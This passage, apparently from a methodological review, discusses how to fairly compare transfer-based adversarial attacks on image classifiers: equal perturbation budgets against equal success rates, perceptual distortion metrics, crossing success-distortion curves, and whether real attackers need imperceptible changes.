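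Generators are easier to test across a range of budgets, because the researcher can clip a trained generator's output to each budget without running a new search. The resulting curve depends on the budget used in training, which was 10/255 for all the generators Zhao and colleagues tested. For GAP, one of these generators, they found that training budgets of 8/255 to 16/255 worked best at every test budget.

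Sweeping the budget is informative only if success depends on it. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on medical images at five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, and success barely changed. For vision transformers, the correlation between success and the L2 norm was 0.014. They conclude that success is a poor indicator of distortion and that researchers should report both.

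Their set-up suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the classifiers probably got most of the pictures wrong before any attack, because they were trained on ImageNet's everyday categories and not on the medical ones. The success rate includes those errors, so if a model misclassifies 80% of the clean images, every attack seems to reach 80% success with almost no distortion. Testing only on images that the target classifies correctly avoids this.

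Comparisons near 100% success are also uninformative because the curves are close together there. Zheng and colleagues say in their 2025 paper on diverse surrogates that 16/255 has become relatively easy for strong attacks, which is one reason to test at 8/255 and 4/255.

### Pareto dominance and crossing curves

One result Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both success and imperceptibility and better on at least one of them. A success rate of 60% at an LPIPS of 0.10 dominates 50% at 0.15. Neither result dominates if one attack reaches 60% at 0.15 and the other reaches 50% at 0.10, so the choice depends on whether the extra success justifies the extra distortion.

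One curve dominates another if it has the higher success rate at every level of distortion. In practice, this applies only where the curves overlap. If one attack never exceeds 45% success, even at the largest budget, the two cannot be compared at 90%. Dominance also depends on the metric, so an attack can dominate on LPIPS but not on FID.

Curves can cross, as in this invented example:

| LPIPS | Success of attack A | Success of attack B |
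|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 80% |

If the points are joined by straight lines, the curves cross at an LPIPS of about 0.13 and a success rate of about 47%. A is less visible at 30% success (0.075, against 0.10 for B), but B is less visible at 60% (0.16, against 0.20 for A). Neither attack is better overall. An attacker with access to both would use A for success rates below about 47% and B for higher ones. Two papers that each compared the attacks at a single success rate could correctly report opposite results.

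### PGD at 16/255 against other attacks at 8/255

Zhao and colleagues ran all their attacks at 8/255 as well as 16/255, which gives two points on every curve. The table shows some of the results. The four targets have no defences.

| Attack and budget | DenseNet-121 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 16/255 | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 0.175 | 33.8 |
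| PGD, 8/255 | 53.9% | 50.7% | 28.0% | 12.7% | 0.058 | 15.2 |
| MI, 8/255 | 67.2% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 17.3% | 0.104 | 20.2 |
| DI, 8/255 | 91.6% | 92.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% | 0.062 | 35.8 |
| FIA, 8/255 | 84.1% | 83.8% | 58.4% | 26.2% | 0.086 | 85.8 |

When both attacks have a budget of 8/255, FIA succeeds more often than PGD but is more visible. FIA at 8/255 also succeeds more often than PGD at 16/255 on all four targets, and it is less visible as measured by LPIPS (0.086 against 0.175), PSNR, SSIM and colour difference. On these measures, an attacker willing to accept PGD's images at 16/255 would do better in both success and visibility with FIA at 8/255.

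Four other attacks at 8/255 beat PGD at 16/255 on every target: NAA, RFA2, the generator attack GAPF, and IAA, which refines the surrogate. All four have an LPIPS below 0.1 and do better than PGD on PSNR, SSIM and colour difference.

FID reverses the result. PGD at 16/255 has an FID of 33.8, lower and therefore better than all five attacks at 8/255, which range from 40.8 to 146.5. But FID tends to rise when an attack disrupts Inception, the network used to compute it, so the higher scores are weak evidence that people would find the images worse.

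DI at 8/255 has a higher success rate than PGD at 16/255 on three targets. On ViT, its rate is half a percentage point lower, a difference of about 25 of the 5,000 photographs. If DI's success rate rises linearly between its two budgets, DI would need a budget of about 8.2/255 to match PGD at 16/255 on ViT, with an LPIPS of roughly 0.065.

The momentum attack MI at 8/255 is less visible than PGD at 16/255, but it succeeds less often on all four targets. Linear interpolation between PGD's two points suggests that PGD would match MI's success on DenseNet-121 at an LPIPS of about 0.119, slightly worse than MI's 0.104. On VGG19 the estimate is 0.107, which is practically a tie. LPIPS probably rises faster at larger budgets, so the interpolation may overstate how visible PGD would be. Momentum's advantage at equal success is therefore small in these results, and it might disappear if PGD were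 tested at budgets in between.

### When the ranking depends on the budget

The ranking of DI and CDA at equal budgets depends on the budget. At 16/255, CDA fools Inception-v3 on 97.8% of the images and DI on 69.8%. At 8/255, CDA fools it on 34.4% and DI on 46.4%.

CDA is more visible than DI at both budgets, so the curves of success against distortion may not cross where the curves of success against budget do. At 8/255, DI dominates, with an LPIPS of 0.062 against CDA's 0.103. At 16/255, neither dominates, because CDA has the higher success rate but an LPIPS of 0.337 against DI's 0.176. If CDA's success rises linearly with LPIPS between its two points, it would fool Inception-v3 on about 54% of the images at an LPIPS of 0.176, compared with 69.8% for DI. DI could therefore be the better attack at that level of visibility, even though its success rate is 28 points lower than CDA's when both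 use a budget of 16/255.

On ViT, the same calculation gives 36.6% for CDA and 36.9% for DI, so the curves may cross near there. These estimates are rough because CDA's success might jump suddenly between 8/255 and 16/255. A proper comparison would need several budgets in that range and results for DI above 16/255.

Attacks swap ranks when the success of one rises faster with the budget than that of another. This seems to be the exception. In the BlackboxBench comparison, Zheng and colleagues found that success rose at about the same rate for most transfer attacks. It rose faster for FIA, NAA, IAA and an attack called DRA, which need higher budgets to stay strong.

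Zheng and colleagues think this is because the four steep attacks work by making an image look like something else to the classifier, which takes larger changes than simply increasing the loss. Their example is a single photograph of a dam, which illustrates the explanation but is not enough to confirm it. At a budget of about 2.5/255, an attack called LGV makes the target label the dam a groyne, a similar-looking barrier built out into the sea, while the four steep attacks fail. At about 10/255, these four draw the target's attention away from the dam.

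RFA has an even steeper curve, fooling ViT on 17.6% of the images at 8/255 and on 73.3% at 16/255. The cause is also clearer. RFA's surrogate is trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, so an attack with that budget has trouble finding a useful direction.

In other sweeps, the same attack has the highest success rate at every budget. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports this result for its own method, which chooses a combination of image transformations for each photograph, at tested budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale.

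*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) expresses the gain from a technique called LI-Boost in units of budget. It adds LI-Boost to the momentum attack and tests budgets from 4/255 to 14/255. At 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, the attack with LI-Boost succeeds more often than plain momentum does at the next larger budget, so LI-Boost helps at least as much as adding 2/255 to the budget. This is a form of equal-success comparison, but it doesn't show that the images look better. LI-Boost encourages neighbouring pixels to change in similar ways, and coarser patterns can be easier to see at the same budget.

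### Sweeps from 2/255 to 32/255

Dai and colleagues published a much fuller set of curves, with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They measured visibility with nine metrics at 16/255 and plotted eight of them, including PSNR, LPIPS and NIQE, across the range of budgets.

The paper concludes that, at equal success, stronger attacks are less visible than weaker ones on almost all the metrics. At a budget of 16/255, PGD scores better on visibility than the stronger attacks, but it succeeds only 32% of the time. DIM, MDCSMEF and OPS reach 32% success at much smaller budgets, where they score better than PGD does at 16/255.

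The budgets needed for equal success can differ greatly. For a success rate of about 50%, the momentum attack needs 22/255 and MDCSMEF needs only 6/255. At 6/255, the RMSE can't exceed 6, so the PSNR is at least 32.6 dB. The momentum attack's PSNR is only 26.9 dB at 16/255 and must be lower at 22/255. At equal success, MDCSMEF's PSNR is therefore more than 5 dB higher.

Unlike the momentum attack, MDCSMEF makes later steps smaller for colour values where the accumulated gradient has weakened, which helps the attack settle instead of jumping back and forth. It also collects several gradients per step, so it needs more computation. Comparing the two attacks at equal success does not account for this extra computation.

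Dai and colleagues answer a different question from Zhao and colleagues, although they present their result as overturning Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that stealthiness may be at odds with transferability. Zhao and colleagues compared how visible the images are when every attack may use 16/255, and almost all of the transfer attacks looked worse than PGD by their metrics. Dai and colleagues call PGD's apparent advantage an artefact of this fixed budget, and compare visibility when every attack succeeds equally often. A stronger attack can look worse at an equal budget and better at equal success, as FIA does in Zhao and colleagues' own results.

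Anyone using a particular attack still faces a trade-off, because a larger budget raises both success and distortion. Switching to a stronger attack and lowering the budget can increase success while reducing distortion. Zhao and colleagues would probably agree, since they also argue that a single norm is a poor basis for comparing visibility.

The success rates of Dai and colleagues are higher than true transfer rates because one of the eight models in the average is the surrogate. They say they follow the default convention of TransferAttack, the collection of attacks behind a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. If an attack fools the surrogate every time, its average success on the targets alone is

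(8 × reported average − 100) / 7.

| Reported average over eight models | Average on the seven targets, if surrogate success is 100% |
|---|---|
| 32.0% (PGD at 16/255) | 22.3% |
| 42.9% (MI at 16/255) | 34.7% |
| 50.0% (the equal-success example) | 42.9% |
| 81.2% (MDCSMEF at 16/255) | 78.5% |

The correction changes the weak attacks most, but it doesn't change their order. It could matter more at small budgets, where attacks may no longer fool the surrogate every time. Even then, if one attack fools the surrogate 10 percentage points less often than another with the same reported average, its average on the targets is only 1.4 points higher, which is far too little to explain the gap between 22/255 and 6/255.

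A larger problem is that attacks with equal average success can differ greatly on individual targets. In Zhao and colleagues' results, DI at 8/255 averages 62.8% over the four targets and PGD at 16/255 averages 54.3%, but PGD does slightly better on ViT. An attacker who cares about one kind of target therefore needs the curve for that kind.

Dai and colleagues didn't test any of this on people, and they name human studies as the natural next step. Viewers would very likely agree with the metrics for budgets as different as 22/255 and 6/255, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that detection rose from 11% at 4/255 to 39% at 8/255 when people could compare an image with its original. But where two attacks need similar budgets and the metrics differ slightly, viewers could easily rank them differently.

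### A penalty on saturation

Dai and colleagues also tried to improve the curves themselves, using the add-on that lowered the momentum attack's RMSE. Called ST, it gives the attack a second goal besides raising the loss J on the correct label. For a perturbation δ, it minimises

−J(δ) + λ‖δ‖∞,

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The pixel budget still applies.

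To limit the largest changes, the attack keeps a second number for every colour value. This number grows where the perturbation stays large, and the attack subtracts it from the next step. The total size of these numbers is limited, and enforcing the limit sets the small ones to zero first. The attack therefore mainly reduces the largest changes and leaves the rest alone. This method can be added to many existing attacks.

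At 16/255, it cut the momentum attack's LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198, or 31%, and its NIQE by 21%, with slightly higher success. All nine metrics improved, so the new version dominates the old one even without matching success rates. The same is true of four of the other six attacks tested. The exceptions are PGD, whose FID got slightly worse, and OPS, whose success fell by 0.4 points. LPIPS fell by an average of 17% across all seven attacks.

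A smaller budget would also have made the distortion less visible, so Dai and colleagues checked whether the penalty does anything more. They compared the attack at several penalty strengths and a budget of 16/255 against the plain momentum attack at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. When the distortion was similarly visible, the attack with the penalty succeeded more often.

The penalty hardly changes the budget an attack needs. For about 50% success, the momentum attack needs 20/255 with the penalty and 22/255 without it, and MDCSMEF needs 6/255 either way. Most of the penalty's benefit must therefore come from how the attack distributes changes within the budget, which comparing budgets alone would not show.

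The size of the improvement also depends on tuning. Dai and colleagues set the penalty's strength separately for each attack, from 0.25 for PGD to 3.9 for OPS, using the values that gave the best visibility scores on the same 1,000 photographs they used for the results. The original attacks got no comparable tuning.

Dai and colleagues kept the old settings when they switched to a vision transformer as the surrogate, and the penalty reduced LPIPS by an average of 7.1% for PGD, MDCSMEF and OPS, compared with 12.2% for the same attacks on ResNet-50. They take the smaller reduction as a sign that better tuning could help. The 7.1% figure also gives a more realistic idea of what an attacker would gain by using the penalty without tuning it first. These results don't affect the comparison between the momentum attack and MDCSMEF, because neither needs the penalty.

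### Attacks designed for low visibility

Other attacks are designed to be hard to see. PerC-AL adds the colour difference to its loss. SSAH discourages changes to the coarse parts of the image, so it mostly alters fine detail. AdvDrop removes fine detail whose absence people are unlikely to notice.

Dai and colleagues compared their best attacks with three others of this kind. PS Attack uses a precomputed map of how much each part of the picture can change before people notice. CAME decides where to put the perturbation using maps of the regions that classifiers rely on. TESSER smooths the perturbation and works only with vision transformers as surrogates, so all the attacks in this test used ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. The table shows the results at a success rate of about 63%; lower values in the table are better.

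| Attack | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| MDCSMEF with the penalty | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| OPS with the penalty | 0.042 | 4.83 |

At the same success rate, OPS has barely a quarter of CAME's LPIPS. The penalty can't account for most of that gap, since it reduced LPIPS by only about 7% on average with this surrogate. OPS is a much stronger attack, so it can reach 63% success with a smaller budget. This supports Dai and colleagues' main claim more than it supports their add-on. MDCSMEF's lead over TESSER is less convincing, because it is clear on LPIPS but the NIQE scores are almost the same.

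The comparison leaves out attacks based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. DiffAttack changes an image's compressed representation inside a diffusion model, and Dai and colleagues report that it takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary attack. AdvAD treats the attack as a diffusion process. Drawing a curve for an attack without a pixel budget requires some other setting that varies its strength.

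*DASH* compares both with its own method, which learns how to combine several existing attacks. The test used CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures, and models trained to resist attack. Each attack has one result per surrogate instead of a curve. These are the averages over three targets for one of the surrogates:

| Attack | Success on targets | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 53.4% | 0.944 |
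| DiffAttack | 68.9% | 0.912 |
| AdvAD | 70.3% | 0.832 |
| DASH | 80.0% | 0.944 |

DASH has both a higher success rate and a higher SSIM than DiffAttack and AdvAD here, so a single result for each attack is enough to rank it above them. Single results can't rank DiffAttack against AdvAD, because AdvAD succeeds slightly more often but has a much lower SSIM. With another surrogate, DASH and AdvAD succeed almost equally often, at 63.1% and 63.7%, so their SSIMs of 0.951 and 0.839 can be compared directly.

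DASH includes SSIM in the loss it optimises, so a high SSIM is partly a result of that optimisation. A metric that none of the attacks optimises, or a test with human viewers, would give a fairer comparison.

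## When an equal-budget comparison is fair

An attack can beat a rival at equal budgets and lose to it at equal success, so researchers have to decide which comparison to trust. The argument against equal budgets runs as follows:

1. A comparison should credit an attack for its method, and not for making a larger change to the image.
2. Researchers give all attacks the same epsilon to make their changes equally visible.
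3. Attacks with the same epsilon differ in how visible their changes are.
4. A larger, more visible change makes an attack transfer better, whatever the method.
5. An equal-budget ranking can therefore put an attack first because of the size of its changes.

This argument relies on Chen and colleagues' distinction between gains from a better method and gains from the settings. Researchers learn something about how attacks work from a better method, while a gain from the settings only shows that the rules were inadequate. Measurements at 16/255 leave little doubt that the visibility of the distortion varies under the same norm cap, but the argument's other premises are easier to dispute.

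### Does filling the budget take skill?

If the rules allow an attacker to change every colour value by 16, one could count using the full allowance as part of a good method. But this is easy to do, because anyone can take a finished perturbation and stretch every positive change to 16 and every negative one to −16. The hard part is choosing which values to raise and which to lower.

Two preliminary tests by Eddoubi and colleagues show how much that choice matters. They used 1,000 images and seven detectors of AI-generated pictures, leaving the target detector out of the surrogates each time. On average, their attack reduced AUROC by 64.8% at 8/255 and 86.8% at 32/255. Random noise under the same caps reduced it by only 9.8% to 15.9%, even though the noise's RMSE works out at about 72% of the cap. At 16/255 that is 11.5, about what Dai and colleagues measured for the momentum attack. A larger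 change therefore seems to help mainly when its direction already fools other models.

The other test varied the step size. At 8/255, steps of 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale reduced AUROC by 64.8%, and steps of 0.05 by only 40.1%. A step of 0.05 is larger than the whole budget, so the first step moves nearly every pixel value to the limit. The larger steps probably changed the images more, although the paper gives no RMSE for them, yet the attack was much weaker. At 16/255, a middle step size of 0.03 worked best.

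Stretching could serve as a control that requires no new gradient calculations. Suppose a new attack beats PGD at 16/255 and also changes the images more. A researcher could stretch both sets of perturbations to the full cap and test them again. If the lead disappears, it probably came from size; otherwise, the new attack's directions are better. The control is imperfect because stretching also magnifies tiny changes whose signs may be close to random, and PGD may have more of them.

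### What the cap is for

Many researchers present the cap as a limit on visibility. In their 2025 paper on diverse surrogates, Zheng and colleagues restrict the altered image to an L-infinity budget "due to the requirement of imperceptibility". Zhao and colleagues describe the cap in their own tests similarly, though they criticise relying on it alone.

But according to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, the cap was originally meant to make attacks easy to evaluate. They say that the paper that introduced FGSM treated norm-limited attacks as a toy problem. The idea was that a small enough change should never alter what a picture shows, so researchers could reuse the original label for every altered image instead of asking people to label it again. Ian Goodfellow worked on both papers, so this account is first-hand.

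For that purpose, the cap only has to be small enough that the original labels stay correct. A picture of a cat covered in coloured speckle still shows a cat, so a classifier that labels it a harp is wrong. Two attacks can therefore be compared fairly even if their distortions look very different.

The cap can also define what a defence is supposed to withstand. If an engineer trains a network to resist every change of up to 8/255, any perturbation within that limit is a legitimate test, whether or not it is visible, and an attacker should use the full budget.

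Neither use supports calling the winning attack stealthy. A norm cap justified as a mathematical rule isn't also evidence that people won't notice the changes.

### When the ranking holds anyway

At small budgets, attacks may differ in LPIPS or PSNR scores even when people can't see a difference. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an altered image is indistinguishable from the original when the norm of the perturbation is small enough. Viewers in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues seldom noticed changes at 4/255, so comparing attacks at that budget comes fairly close to holding visibility constant, at least for the kind of perturbation in that study.

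The limit varies from person to person. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people can tell two images apart depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

Small budgets are practical for only some attacks. At 4/255, momentum combined with DI still succeeded often enough in Zheng and colleagues' untargeted tests for methods to be compared, but Yuan and colleagues' targeted attack on chatbots barely worked.

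An equal-budget ranking can also hold at 16/255 if the winner isn't noticeably more visible than the loser. DI's lead over PGD is an example, since DI adds almost no measured distortion. Each pair of attacks has to be checked, because a ranking can reflect greater distortion rather than a better method, but doesn't always. If one attack has both the higher success rate and the lower distortion, the result stands at that budget. If the more successful attack is also clearly more visible, as CDA is when compared with DI, success rates alone can't show which has the better method.

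### Do attackers need to hide their changes?

Visible distortion matters less if real attackers don't care whether people notice it. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker has to achieve and looked for realistic examples of each kind.

| What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the altered input from the original | No compelling example found |
| The original content survives | A pirated boxing broadcast that evades a copyright filter |
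| The input looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| The input carries a certain kind of content | A spam image with an advertisement |
| The system makes the desired mistake | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with an indistinguishable change, and found none that convinced them. A less visible change could still be useful, for instance because it is easier to deny or works for longer. But if an invisible change fails, the attacker can usually try a visible one. For example, someone pirating a boxing match can crop the video oddly because viewers will put up with it.

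Even when a person compares images, a small perturbation may not help. Suppose an intruder tries to pass a face-recognition checkpoint as an employee. The system finds the employee's photograph, and a guard compares it with the person at the door. A perturbation that fools only the camera is useless because the guard sees two different faces, so the intruder needs a disguise that fools both. Protecting personal photographs from misuse, as Vu and colleagues propose, is a better example of when small changes matter, but there the person who adds the perturbation is defending the photograph.

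In the stolen phone case, nobody looks at the image, so the thief can use a mask, a printed face or anything else that unlocks the phone. Neither a cap of 16/255 nor an LPIPS score is much use for assessing this threat.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) go further and argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that anyone had traced to adversarial examples. They also examined web pages from a security company's phishing detector, which looks for sites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks.

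This evidence is suggestive, but an attack that nobody notices won't appear in a database of incidents. In their presentation of the work, Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

Newer evidence from phishing supports the same conclusion. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected more than 451,000 real phishing pages, examined 6,000 that detectors had missed, and identified 13 kinds of visible manipulation. One page showed Facebook's lower-case logo in capitals and another font, and others had no logo at all. The page has to convince the victim, who normally has no original to compare it with, so the attacker can change a great deal. However, the researchers inspected the pages by eye and could have overlooked perturbations too faint to see. In their own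 tests, gradient-based changes to logos also fooled detectors and transferred between them, so the absence of such attacks in the sample doesn't mean they wouldn't work.

In some fields there is no picture to inspect. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that an outsider can't obtain the gradients of software that looks for intruders in network traffic, and would do better with changes that need no knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) partly answers this objection by pointing out that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same procedure by trying random changes and keeping the best one. Tests with gradients can therefore still reveal weaknesses that a less sophisticated attacker might find.

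Goodfellow also disagrees with part of the paper he wrote with Gilmer. He argues that some errors are especially dangerous because attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. Transfer attacks exploit this kind of error. He defends work on small perturbations as basic research that may help security later.

The evidence suggests that attackers often need to avoid suspicion or keep the content recognisable, but rarely need a change that nobody could detect by comparing the image with the original. Strict imperceptibility is therefore a poor general test of how dangerous an attack is.

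### Choosing a comparison for the purpose

Researchers compare attacks to test defences, estimate real threats and find out which methods transfer best, and each purpose needs a different comparison.

Equal budgets work well for testing a defence. The tester sets a cap, lets every attack use the full budget and records the worst result. Eddoubi and colleagues use their benchmark this way and describe its perturbations at 16/255 and 32/255 as bounded worst cases. At 16/255, the benchmark's images reduced the AUROC of five independently trained detectors by 20.0% to 81.1%. A detector that fails this test isn't robust, but one that passes could still be vulnerable to an attack aimed directly at it.

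A larger budget should never make the strongest possible attack weaker, because the attacker can use less of it. The AUROC of Effort, one of the five detectors, fell by 20.5% at 8/255 and 20.0% at 16/255. The difference is tiny, but an attacker with the larger budget could have submitted the 8/255 images. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that a stronger attack was missed in the test.

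Passing a test under one cap is also weak evidence of robustness to changes outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that had withstood many attacks within its L-infinity cap. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digit readable, and found an error after a median of six tries.

To estimate a real threat, researchers should start with the situation in which the attack would be used. If a moderator sees uploads without the originals, researchers should measure how often each attack gets past both the classifier and the moderator. Comparing attacks at equal success rates is useful here because it shows how visible each attack has to be to work as often as the attacker needs. If nobody looks at the images, visibility doesn't matter, and researchers should compare attacks by their success and the resources they require.

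This comparison should also include the simplest alternative, the "test set attack" that Gilmer and colleagues suggest, in which the attacker submits unaltered images and hopes for a mistake. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, ViT misclassified 5.3% of the clean photographs. If the errors are independent, an attacker who submits 20 such photographs has about a 66% chance that ViT misclassifies at least one. This doesn't help an attacker who needs a particular picture to be misclassified, but it may be enough for someone who doesn't care which one is.

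Computing time and the number of queries don't fully measure the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

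The argument that equal budgets are unfair is strongest when the purpose is to rank methods. A researcher who wants to know whether a new idea improves transfer has to separate its effect from the effects of the size of the image change, the number of steps and the amount of computation. An equal-budget test is a reasonable start, but if the winning attack's distortion is also more visible, the researcher should add a comparison at equal RMSE or a success-distortion curve. The equal-RMSE comparison is better for finding out why an attack transfers, and the curve for choosing which attack to use.

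### What the alternatives cost

Zheng and colleagues compared their new attack with 23 others. The table shows what different comparisons of 24 attacks would involve if each attack needs one run per budget.

| Comparison | Attack runs | Choice that can change the ranking | Can it use published results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budget | 24 | The budget | Yes, if the other settings match |
| Equal budget, with distortion reported | 24 | How much weight to give distortion | Yes, for success rates |
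| Equal budget and equal RMSE | 24, plus tuning | The shared RMSE | Rarely |
| Success-distortion curves from five budgets | 120 | The metric, and the success level if there is only one | Only for budgets already tested |

The extra computation can be substantial. Eddoubi and colleagues' attack on seven surrogates took eight hours on one high-end graphics processor. If every run took that long, 24 attacks would take eight days at one budget and 40 days at five.

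A researcher who wants to compare only two attacks at 50% success can save some of this work. If success rises steadily with the budget and an attack reaches 50% by 32/255, repeatedly halving the range finds the smallest sufficient whole-number budget in five runs. A five-point curve takes the same number of runs but locates the budget less precisely. Full curves are better when the attacks might rank differently at another success level.

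More computation doesn't solve the problem of choosing a metric. Dai and colleagues say that no metric is perfect and report nine. With that many, an attack can easily look best on at least one, so researchers should choose their main metric before they see the results.

Changing the standard would also make older results harder to use. Most papers that report success at 16/255 don't give the RMSE, and readers can't calculate it from the success rate. They can't always rerun the old attacks either. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed papers on adversarial machine learning from four major security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only half had public code.

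Researchers can avoid much of this loss by keeping 16/255 as one of their test budgets and publishing the altered images. Others can then calculate a new metric or run a user study without repeating the attack. Eddoubi and colleagues released theirs as PNG files, and saving them in that format changed the measured drop in AUROC by at most half a percentage point.
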